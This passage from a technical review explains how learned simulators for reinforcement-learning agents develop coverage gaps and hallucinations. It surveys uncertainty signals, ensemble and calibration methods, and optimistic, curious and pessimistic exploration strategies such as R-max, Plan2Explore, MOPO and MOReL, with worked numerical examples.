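The refinement loop is a form of retraining in that each simulator shapes the data for the next, and a simulator the loop settles on is a stable point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard formulation of retraining lets deployment change both the inputs and the outcomes that follow from given inputs. But in the refinement loop, a new policy changes only how often the agent meets each state and action. The transition probabilities $T$ stay the same unless the environment contains people or programs that adapt to the agent.

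If the class of simulators contains $T$, then $T$ fits the data from every policy, so the loop always has a correct model to settle on. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because a self-confirming model would also be stable. If the class doesn't contain $T$, the best-fitting model changes with the policy, as it did for the monopolist. The convergence condition is then hard to satisfy, because a small change in the simulator can change the optimal route and therefore most of the data.

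Refinement loops also usually keep their old data, whereas the basic retraining procedure fits only the newest. Keeping the old data reduces overcorrection. In the worked case with $\varepsilon=-1.5$, where a high prediction lowers the outcome, refitting to only the newest data gives predictions of 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, which swing wider each time. Refitting to all the data so far gives 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.39, which approach the stable point at 0.4. With $\varepsilon=+1.5$, pooling the data slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

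The largest difference is in how success is measured. Performative prediction evaluates a model by its loss on the data that the model brings about. By that standard, the model of the two routes is both stable and optimal, since its error is zero. The agent still incurs a cost of 5 instead of 4, but the prediction loss does not include that extra cost.

### Priors that prevent exploration

Even a very open-minded learner can fall into the trap. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not in general those of the actions it doesn't take. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this gap can keep AIXI from exploring at all.

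They start from an ordinary prior mixture of environments $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. They then construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first deviation it switches to a reward of zero for ever, which they call hell. The new prior gives weight $\tfrac12$ to $\nu$ and $q/2$ to $\xi$, where $q$ is a small number. (The weights need not add up to 1 in this theory.) While the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same observations, so no observation can shift the balance between them. The agent's belief in hell stays at $1/(1+q)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation is therefore worth at most

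$$\frac{q}{1+q}<q,$$

and the agent sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $q$ from doing so. For $q=0.01$ the belief in hell is 99%. An agent whose policy earns 0.02 out of a possible 1 will not try anything else.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent can fail even though the prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one. This can happen even in a simple world. According to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any slot-machine arm with a nonzero expected reward.

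The construction is adversarial, and it doesn't show that the priors people choose in practice are like this. Neural simulators have no explicit prior, but how a network extrapolates to actions missing from its data plays the same role, and data from the agent's own policy don't correct that extrapolation directly. The known remedies change how the agent acts. Leike and Hutter mention an added exploration component and optimism about untried actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the route example with $p=0.2$, such an agent would have a one-in-five chance of taking B on the first draw.

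### A coverage factor for each policy

Suwandi measures how much of this trouble comes from missing data. His planning bound contains a factor for each policy, which he defines as

$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{t,h,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_{\xi,t}(h,a)}{d^{\beta}_{\xi,t}(h,a)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data, and $d^{\pi}_{\xi,t}(h,a)$ is the probability that, at step $t$, an agent following $\pi$ has complete history $h$ and chooses action $a$. This probability and the corresponding one for $\beta$ are taken under the ideal mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, before the outcome of the action is known. The ratio is 0 if neither policy reaches the pair $(h,a)$ and infinite if only $\pi$ does.

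This is stricter than the coverage ratio for states and actions, because two runs that reach the same state by different paths have different histories. If $\beta$ chooses between two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 actions has about a one in a million chance of occurring. A policy that always takes that sequence has a factor of about a million, even if the data contain every individual state and action many times.

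Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $\xi$ and $\hat\pi$ the policy that planning in the learned simulator selects. For returns $V$ between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

$$V_\xi^{\pi^*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\zeta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\eta}\,\Big(\sqrt{\kappa_{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{\kappa_{\hat\pi}}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is again the simulator's excess prediction loss per run in bits, and $\zeta$ is the amount by which planning falls short of the best policy in the simulator. With perfect planning, $\eta=0.0001$, $\kappa_{\hat\pi}=1$ and $\kappa_{\pi^*}=100$, the loss is at most about 0.065.

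In one-off training, the dangerous factor is usually the learned policy's. In a loop that has settled, that policy collects the data, so its factor approaches 1, the lowest possible value, if the newest data dominate. The factor of a better policy may be infinite, as in Suwandi's example of a simulator that is accurate wherever its own policy goes. In that example, the safe action gives a reward of 1 half the time, as the simulator predicts. Another action gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten, but the simulator predicts one in ten. All the data come from the safe action, so $\eta$ is zero and $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ is 1, yet the agent loses 0.4 per decision, entirely because $\kappa_{\pi^*}$ is infinite.

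The bound measures loss relative to the ideal mixture $\xi$, not the true environment. If $\xi$ is dogmatic, a simulator that reproduces it perfectly will also reproduce the lack of exploration it leads to, and the bound will correctly give a loss of zero.

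## How are gaps in coverage found?

If an agent always takes route A, its simulator can predict those trips perfectly and still be wrong about route B. One way to find such a gap is to send the agent down route B and compare the prediction with the outcome. This measures the simulator's error but requires a real trial, and there are usually far more untried actions than available trials. Developers therefore also need an uncertainty signal, a number computed without the true outcome that should rise where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Because this signal only estimates the error, its designers have to check it against measured errors.

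### Measuring the error after acting

Developers usually measure a simulator's error by replaying a real run. They record the agent's actions and observations, start the simulator from the same opening moments and feed it the same actions. If the environment is deterministic, any difference between the predicted and recorded observations is an error. A single recording is weak evidence when the environment is random, because a simulator that predicts a skid in three runs out of ten may be exactly right even if the car did not skid in the recorded run.

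For video, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the similarity of two images in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared pixel error is ten times smaller. Since most of a picture often stays still, a poor simulator can score well, so the paper subtracts the score of a baseline that repeats the last real frame. A gain of 3 decibels means roughly half the baseline's squared error, and a gain of zero or less means the simulator did no better than the baseline. Pixel scores can still miss important errors. A ball of 4 by 4 pixels covers 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image, so a simulator that leaves out the ball may score almost as well as one that includes it.

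### Predicting the error before acting

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the environment. Only epistemic uncertainty points to a coverage gap. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), high epistemic uncertainty in a region suggests that more data from that region would improve the model.

The most common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of $M$ simulators trained on the same recordings. If $\hat f_m(s,a)$ is the next state that simulator $m$ predicts and $\bar f(s,a)$ is the average prediction, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the disagreement as

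$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2.$$

Suppose three models predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 minutes for route A, and 7, 10 and 13 minutes for route B, which the agent has never taken. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is about 0.007 for A and 6 for B. The models typically differ only in random details of training, such as their starting weights. These details affect the predictions more where recordings are scarce, because there is less data to push the models towards the same prediction. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that ensembles capture the part of the uncertainty that comes from this randomness, which appears to be the larger part.

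Coverage can also be estimated directly from the distance between a new situation and the nearest recorded ones, or from the density of recordings around it. The distance measure has to reflect what matters for the prediction. Comparing pixels can be misleading, because a slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel but hardly affects what happens next, while a tiny shift of a gripper changes few pixels but may matter a great deal. A situation far from the recorded ones may also be easy to predict, such as an unfamiliar stretch of straight road.

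A third kind of signal comes from the real-or-simulated classifier that Eysenbach and colleagues use. They train it on pairs that share a real state and action, where one transition ends in the recorded next state and the other in the simulator's prediction. The classifier's output $C$ is the probability that a transition is real. An ideal classifier gives

$$C=\frac{T}{T+\hat T},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{T}{\hat T}.$$

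For the jump that the simulator makes ten times too likely to succeed, $C$ is about 0.09 for a simulated success. If the simulator gets every probability right, $C$ is one half for every possible outcome, however random the environment. But the training pairs need real outcomes, so the classifier has to extrapolate inside a coverage gap, just as the simulator does.

### Three kinds of failure and three signals

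To study where simulators fail, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded runs, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks. These include walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. Each task comes with actions, rewards and a working environment, so the researchers controlled what the simulator learned from and could collect new outcomes to compare with its predictions. They used 200 tasks for the main training and held out the other ten.

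The recordings come from trained controllers, random actions, no action and people using a keyboard. Hansen and Wang also disturbed the trained controllers, for example by reversing or dropping some of their actions, so that the data would include mistakes and recoveries. Coverage is still uneven. The 20 tasks with the most video supply 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%.

The simulator has about 350 million parameters and largely follows the design of Dreamer 4. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator, it has an encoder, a decoder and a dynamics network that predicts the next code, which here consists of 4,096 numbers. The dynamics network starts with random noise and turns it into a prediction over several denoising steps. A different random seed gives different starting noise and possibly a different prediction.

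Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. They distinguish three kinds, according to the stage at which they arise:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misread the scene. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The error is there before the simulator has predicted anything.
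- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction ignores the action. To test for this, the researchers shuffle the actions among different recordings. They count actions as ignored if this raises the prediction error by less than 10%.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout departs from possible physics. In Pong, for example, a ball that has gone out of play may suddenly reappear. In the tests, a rollout counts as diverged if it scores no better than the frozen picture.

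The signals need no labels and no further training. The round-trip residual starts from a predicted code $\hat z$, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original code:

$$u_r=\big\lVert \hat z-\text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\big\rVert.$$

A corrupted scene that the encoder cannot represent well will change during encoding and leave a large residual. Flow instability, $u_f$, measures how much the network's estimate of the finished prediction changes during the second half of denoising. If the context and action clearly determine the outcome, the estimate should settle early. The variance across seeds, $u_s$, measures how widely predictions differ when the network starts from the same past and action but different noise.

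All three signals also rise when a lot changes on screen, so even a good simulator produces larger residuals and more variation for a fast arcade game than for a slow robot arm. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by $m$, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. A residual of 2 becomes 0.5 when $m$ is 4, while a residual of 1 becomes 2 when $m$ is 0.5, so the quieter scene now has the higher score.

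### How well do the signals predict failure?

Hansen and Wang tested the signals on about 9,000 sequences of 24 frames, taken from the 200 training tasks but held back from training. They compared each signal with the rollout's PSNR gain on every sequence. Sequences with a higher signal generally had worse rollouts. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1, was about −0.80 for each signal.

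They also used AUROC to test how well each signal separates tasks with a given failure from tasks without it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task with the failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Actions ignored | Scene diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
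| Variance across seeds, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest recordings | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of recorded frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Dividing by motion clearly helps, but for diverged scenes, motion alone does nearly as well as the best signal and slightly better than the residual. The scoring may explain this. When a scene barely moves, a rollout can hardly do better than a frozen picture, so it easily counts as diverged. The signal is also large in these scenes because it is divided by a small amount of motion. Some of the correlation of 0.80 may reflect how much the scenes move rather than how much the simulator has failed to learn. For ignored actions, the signals have a clearer advantage over motion.

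The correlation also pools sequences from 200 very different tasks. A signal could correlate well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it ranked situations within a task poorly. A refinement loop for one robot or one game needs a good within-task ranking to decide where to collect more data.

### Is every failure a coverage gap?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their evidence is strongest for the encoder and decoder, which reconstructed images with a PSNR of 38.3 decibels on ten training tasks and 17.3 on ten held-out tasks. After further training that included recordings from the held-out tasks, the same network reached 38.0 on them. Wan 2.1, a publicly available encoder and decoder trained on a far larger collection of images, scored about 36.5 on both sets without adjustment. In both cases, broader data nearly eliminated the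 difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence for the other two failures is less direct. In maps of four tasks, the round-trip residual was highest where recordings were sparse, especially around the edges of the region the agents had visited. But these maps only relate coverage to a signal, and the correlation of 0.80 only relates the signals to rollout quality. A network that was too small or badly designed might also produce unstable denoising and poor rollouts, so a high signal doesn't establish the cause. The more direct measures of coverage in the table predict failure less well, and the number of frames barely predicts it. The number of frames is a crude measure, though, because a swinging pendulum needs far fewer frames than a game with many different rooms.

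Hansen and Wang also changed the data, by resampling the recordings and by collecting new ones, and the failures became less frequent. This supports coverage as a cause more strongly than a correlation would. It doesn't show that coverage is the only cause, because they didn't keep the data fixed and vary the size or design of the dynamics network. Other causes do exist, since more data would not fix the deterministic simulators of the road and the ledge, and changing only the method made the text-based simulators more accurate over long horizons.

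The evidence supports the paper's claim that coverage is the main cause better than the claim that it is the inherent cause. Hansen and Wang say the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of their surroundings.

### When the models agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble's disagreement leaves out any error that all its members share. For a true value $y$, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

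$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+u.$$

The disagreement $u$ can be computed without knowing $y$, unlike the squared error of the average prediction. Suppose the three models predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 minutes for route B, which really takes 4. Their disagreement is about 0.007, the same as for the familiar route A, but their average squared error is about 36.

Models that share a design and a dataset can easily share errors. Ten deterministic simulators of the ledge would agree perfectly, all predicting no falls. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, shows the same effect in a regression problem. The ensemble's average prediction was biased, but its members agreed, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The bias also inflated the ensemble's estimate of the noise in the data, although there was almost none. Other methods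 have similar problems, because most of them restrain the model during training, which introduces bias.

Disagreement between models may be less useful when the models are larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty estimates can collapse as networks grow, in tests ranging from simple networks to large vision models. He suggests that a large network may already act like an average of many smaller ones. If each network averages 100 independent sub-models, the variance between networks is a hundredth of the variance between sub-models. Splitting a large network into diverse parts recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

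*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging trend. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that ensembles can reveal and a part that they cannot, and finds that the first part's share grows as language models get larger. Both results can hold, since disagreement may shrink while the hidden error shrinks faster. Neither study tested learned simulators, so it is unclear which effect would matter more for them.

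### Randomness and ignorance

Variance across seeds has a different weakness. Hansen and Wang interpret this variance as epistemic uncertainty, but different seeds of a single generative model also sample different possible outcomes. A perfect simulator of a die would show different faces for different seeds, so its variance would stay high however many throws the developers recorded. An ensemble can avoid this problem if each member predicts probabilities. With enough data, every member gives each face a probability of one in six, so the members agree.

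Variance across seeds can also be too low. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on nine scenes with known odds, such as a thrown die, a ball falling through rows of pegs and a person turning left or right at a junction. Each generator made 32 videos of each scene, differing only in the random seed. Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same face of the die in all 32, so someone measuring its variance across seeds would conclude that it was certain of an unpredictable outcome.

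Most of the generators put too much probability on a few outcomes. Of the 44 combinations of scene and generator with enough usable videos for a test, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. With 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large errors, so the other 16 may also be wrong. These generators take a picture and a text description as input, not an agent's actions, but a learned simulator can fail in the same way. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom simulator did so at its lowest temperature.

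### Learning to estimate the error

Another approach is to train a network to predict the simulator's error. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network, called a probe, to a video simulator for robots. The probe reads the simulator's internal values and estimates, for each small part of the compressed image, the probability $q$ that the prediction error is below a chosen threshold. The true error is known during training, so each part is labelled $y=1$ if its error is below the threshold and $y=0$ if not. One of the training losses is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, which is lowest on average when $q$ equals the true frequency. For example, if the error is below the threshold 70% of the time, an estimate of $q=0.7$ gives an average loss of 0.21, while an overconfident estimate of $q=1$ gives 0.30.

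A probe is calibrated if its estimates match how often the error is below the threshold. Of the parts with an estimate of 80%, for example, 80% should have an error below the threshold. On test runs from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the average gap between estimate and frequency was 7.3 percentage points. Mei and colleagues also tested a version trained on another collection, Bridge, under conditions that differed from its training data. They ran a real robot arm 50 times in a toy kitchen and varied the background, lighting, clutter, target object and appearance of the gripper. The average gap in these runs was 10 points.

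A well-calibrated signal can still fail to locate gaps. If 60% of all predictions are accurate, a probe that outputs 60% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing where to collect data. Confidence also needs to be lower where the error is larger. On DROID, the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.15. In a separate comparison of methods it was −0.36, while the variance across repeated videos had a correlation of 0.42 with the error. The variance was slightly more informative, but computing it requires generating several videos for every prediction. These figures aren't comparable with Hansen and Wang's 0.80, which is for whole sequences from many tasks rather than small parts of an image.

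The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for situations that resemble the training data, so the evidence for calibration inside a coverage gap comes from experiments such as the toy kitchen experiment.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ConfAL-WM*, attached a similar probe to a robot simulator with 2.33 billion parameters. The rank correlation between predicted risk and actual error was 0.54 for small patches of the compressed image and about 0.59 for frames and for whole tasks. Liu and colleagues also compared the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk with the 5% that had the largest errors. Of the patches in either group, 13% were in both, so the probe found a little under a quarter of the worst patches, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The probe therefore seems more useful for choosing which tasks need more recordings than for locating a particular error. They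 had trained it on 6,248 recordings from the same collection of tasks, so the test doesn't show how well it would rank a task with no recordings.

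## Should the agent explore a gap or avoid it, and which data fill it best?

An agent can use an uncertainty signal to seek out coverage gaps or to avoid them. Let $u(s,a)$ be the signal for a state and action, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and let $\lambda$ be a positive weight. Training the policy on the reward $r+\lambda u$ encourages it to visit uncertain states and actions, while $r-\lambda u$ discourages it.

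In the two-route example, three simulators predicted 7, 10 and 13 minutes for the untried route B, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 6. They agreed on about 5 minutes for route A. With $\lambda=1$, the bonus lowers B's adjusted time to 4, so the agent takes B. The penalty raises it to 16, so the agent stays on A. If B really takes 4 minutes, the bonus saves a minute on every later trip. The penalty is the better choice if B crosses a collapsed bridge, because it keeps the agent off that route. Neither the bonus nor the penalty has much effect when the simulators agree on a wrong answer, because $u$ is then close to zero.

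### Optimism about untried actions

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) makes the bonus as large as possible by assuming that every unfamiliar action is as good as any action could be. The algorithm counts how many times the agent has tried each pair of state and action. Until a pair's count reaches $K$, the agent's model predicts that the pair leads to a fictitious state where the agent receives the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ at every step forever. The agent computes the best policy in this model and follows it until the count for some pair reaches $K$. It then replaces the fictitious prediction for that pair with the observed frequencies and plans again.

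The agent never has to decide whether to explore. Its model is nearly accurate for familiar pairs and can only overestimate the value of the others, so the predicted value of the policy it picks is at least about as high as the real value of the best policy. If a real run of the chosen policy seldom reaches an unfamiliar pair, the model is accurate for almost everything that happens, and the policy is close to the best. If the run often reaches unfamiliar pairs, their counters fill up, which can't continue indefinitely because the number of counters is finite.

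Brafman and Tennenholtz use the argument to prove a guarantee. For an environment with $N$ states and $k$ actions, let $T$ be the number of steps a good policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, R-max comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in $N$, $k$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The polynomial is large, since the proof sets $K$ to at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$. With ten states, $T=10$, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 64 billion tries of every action in every state.

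Under R-max, a model can't become self-confirming by underrating an untried action, because untried actions look as good as possible. This guarantee requires the agent to recognise each state exactly and know $R_{\max}$ in advance. It also assumes the realizable setting, where the agent's table of frequencies can represent the true environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider the result interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other, which isn't the case on the road with the ledge and the pit. There, an R-max agent would stay on the ledge to see what happens, and would learn about the pit by falling into it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which defines a policy's value as its return from the worst starting state, because every policy does equally badly from the pit.

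Counting also stops working when states seldom repeat. Two camera images are almost never identical, so every counter would stay near zero and everything would look equally worth exploring. Larger problems need a learned signal instead of a counter.

### Curiosity and the trap of noise

Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the controller where the simulator predicts badly. Using prediction error directly as the reward has two drawbacks. The agent can measure the error only after visiting a place, so it is rewarded for returning to places that were new last time. The error also never fades where the environment is random. If the agent can throw a die, for example, the best single prediction is 3.5, and the average squared error of that prediction is about 2.9 however many throws the agent has recorded. An agent rewarded for prediction error could go on throwing the die forever.

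Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, address both problems with an agent called Plan2Explore. It trains a simulator and, alongside it, five small networks that each predict the code of the next image from the simulator's current state and an action. Their disagreement is the only reward during exploration. The loop starts with a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

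1. Train the simulator on all the data so far.
2. Train the five small networks on the same data.
3. Train an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with disagreement as the reward.
4. Run that policy in the real environment and add the recording to the data.

Because the policy trains inside the learned simulator, it can plan a route to a place that is likely to be unfamiliar, even when the route takes many steps through familiar places. After the agent visits and the networks train on the new recordings, their predictions about that place differ less, so the policy has less incentive to return.

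The die loses its appeal too. Each network learns to predict the average throw, and if each has seen 100 throws of its own, the variance between their predictions is only about 0.03. Sekar and colleagues relate this to the expected information gain, the amount that the next observation $s'$ would reveal about the right parameters $w$ of the model:

$$I(s';w\mid s,a)=H(s'\mid s,a)-H(s'\mid w,s,a).$$

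The first entropy $H$ measures the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second measures the randomness that would remain if the parameters were known. For a die that the agent understands well, both are about 2.6 bits, so another throw would teach it almost nothing. An agent that used the variance across a generative model's random seeds as its bonus would still be rewarded for throwing the die, because that variance includes the die's own randomness.

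Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks with only camera images as input. They revealed each task's reward after exploration ended, then trained a policy inside the simulator without further real data. These policies did nearly as well as an earlier version of Dreamer that had received the reward throughout. This is good evidence that broad exploration can prepare a simulator for tasks nobody has specified yet. However, the tasks involved simple simulated bodies, and the agent could explore for about 1,000 episodes without breaking anything.

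### Pessimism when trials are dangerous

Many developers can't let an agent experiment in the real environment. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) covers such a case, since nobody would give patients untested doses to improve a simulator. The agent has to learn from existing records, and it needs protection against the simulator's errors where there are few records.

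*MOPO* (2020) gives the agent this protection by training it on the penalised reward $r-\lambda u$. Write $U(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of $u$ over an imagined rollout of policy $\pi$, and suppose that $\lambda U(\pi)$ is at least as large as the simulator's error about the return of $\pi$, for every policy. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return, then for any other policy $\pi$

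$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-\lambda U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-\lambda U(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The outer inequalities use the assumption about the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ scored highest in the comparison. The agent therefore does about as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. The final bound does not depend on the learned policy's own uncertainty. Ross and Bagnell needed new data from each learned policy to achieve something similar. This bound instead requires $u$ to bound the true error even where there are no recordings. Ensemble disagreement does not guarantee this, since the members may share an error.

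*MOReL* (2020) replaces the graded penalty with a hard boundary. A detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. Known pairs behave as the simulator predicts, while unknown pairs lead to HALT, a state with reward $-\kappa$ that the agent can never leave. R-max does the opposite and sends unknown pairs to a fictitious state with maximum reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses MOReL together with the graded-penalty method and treats the hard boundary as their main difference. A graded penalty lets the agent cross a slightly uncertain region for a large reward, while a hard boundary sends it to HALT once the uncertainty passes the threshold.

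*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the penalty in methods like MOPO should reflect ignorance, not randomness. A cautious agent that confuses the two will avoid a profitable dice game even when it knows the odds exactly.

Robotics researchers also use this approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) fits a simulator to existing robot recordings and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward of every imagined transition. The training algorithm also limits how far each update can change the policy.

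Pessimism has a drawback even when it works. The chemotherapy paper observes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the data, although well-calibrated uncertainty and a suitable $\lambda$ should in theory lead only to safe improvements. The drawback is greater inside a refinement loop, because an agent that avoids a gap doesn't collect the data to fill it. Optimistic errors normally attract the agent to the places where real data will correct them, and the penalty removes that attraction. Suppose the three simulators had predicted 2, 4 and 6 minutes for route B. An agent that trusts the average would take B, since 4 is less than 5, and would learn its real travel time. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty raises the estimate for B to about 6.7 minutes, and the agent stays on A for good.

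Training two policies in the same simulator can avoid this conflict. One seeks uncertainty and collects data under supervision, while the other avoids uncertainty and performs the actual task. Plan2Explore already uses separate policies for exploration and for the task.

### Repairing a gap without visiting it

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a third response, in which a judge compares transitions generated by the simulator and picks the more realistic one. The judge needn't be an expert at the task, because most people can see that a character has walked through a wall. The question has to be about realism, because a judge who is asked which run through a maze is better might choose one that cuts through a wall, which would reinforce the exploit.

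For two single transitions from the same situation to outcomes $x$ and $y$, the method takes the simulator's own probabilities as its prediction of the judge's choice:

$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\frac{\hat T(x\mid s,a)}{\hat T(x\mid s,a)+\hat T(y\mid s,a)}.$$

If the simulator gives the agent a 60% chance of passing through a wall and a 20% chance of stopping at it, the predicted chance that the judge will prefer stopping is only 25%. When the judge does prefer stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through. RENEW concentrates these comparisons on states where an ensemble disagrees most, and recalculates the disagreement after each round of training.

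Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained simulators on a few hundred real transitions from small mazes, then on 1,600 preference labels. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, targeted preference questions raised the share of transitions predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly over states. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, targeted questions improved the simulator, but 100,000 evenly spread questions made it slightly worse, probably because training on transitions it already predicted well overwrote some correct knowledge.

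However, each label carries little information. When the simulators learned small environments from scratch without targeting, they needed about a million labels to match the accuracy that 1,000 real transitions gave. The judge in these tests was a program that measured the distance to the true outcome, so the tests don't show how well human judges would do. People would probably notice a car driving through a building, but they couldn't tell whether route B takes 4 minutes or 10, because both are plausible. Preferences can therefore remove absurd errors from a gap but can't supply facts that the judge doesn't know.

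### Fifty recordings per task from five sources

Developers who can run real trials next have to decide who or what should control the system while it records. Hansen and Wang compared five sources of data on the ten tasks they had held out of MMBench2: an agent that did nothing, random actions, a trained expert, a person at a keyboard, and a curious agent. The curious agent simulated many possible action sequences and carried out the one with the highest round-trip residual relative to scene motion, replanning every 16 steps. For each source, they recorded 50 runs per task and fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained simulator on those runs, together with the matching recordings from ten familiar tasks.

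They then tested each simulator by planning with it. The planner imagined sequences of 32 actions, kept and refined the better ones, then executed the first 16 actions before planning again. Scores run from 0 to 1. The prediction gain is again relative to a frozen picture.

| New data | Prediction gain, unseen tasks (dB) | Planning score, unseen tasks | Planning score, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
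| None | −12.5 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

An agent acting at random without a simulator scored 0.118 on the unseen tasks. The curious agent's recordings led to about 90% of the score that expert or human recordings did, and collecting them didn't require anyone who already knew how to do the tasks. The combined set did best on the unseen tasks, but it was also five times as large if each source contributed all its recordings.

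On the unseen tasks, recordings of inaction and of random actions improved prediction by more than 13 decibels, but the planner did worse with them than with no new data. Part of the explanation is that nearly all the improvement depended on teaching the simulator to draw the new scenes, which it can learn from recordings of almost any behaviour. When Hansen and Wang kept the encoder and decoder fixed and fine-tuned only the dynamics network, the gain stayed at around −11 decibels for both sources. They add that planning tests the simulator mainly along the narrow path to the goal. An agent that does nothing won't travel that path, and one that acts at random seldom gets far along it.

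This explains a small benefit from fine-tuning better than it explains a loss. The untuned simulator predicted the new tasks much worse than a frozen picture would, so it is surprising that planning with it beat random actions. A possible reason is that the planner starts its search from the suggestions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and this policy may have carried over some useful actions from similar tasks. If fine-tuning also taught the policy to imitate an agent that stands still, the planner would have started from worse suggestions. The scores don't separate the policy's contribution from the simulator's.

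The differences may also be partly due to chance. Each task had three test episodes, so every score in the table is the average of only 30 episodes. If an episode could score only 0 or 1, an average near 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.09, larger than the difference between curiosity and expert data or between random actions and no new data. Partial scores would reduce this error. The familiar tasks give another reason for caution, because doing nothing helped there and the combined set did worse than doing nothing. The most credible result is that, in both sets of tasks, expert and human recordings led to higher scores than curiosity did, and curiosity did better than random actions.

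The prediction scores also depend on the test. Hansen and Wang measured prediction separately on expert runs and on human play. On expert runs, fine-tuning on expert recordings improved prediction by 2.6 decibels, and fine-tuning on human recordings improved it by 2.2. On human play, the gains were 5.6 decibels from human recordings, 3.6 from random actions and 3.0 from expert recordings. No source was best on both tests, as the coverage ratio would suggest, because it is always relative to a particular policy.

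### Using old recordings more evenly

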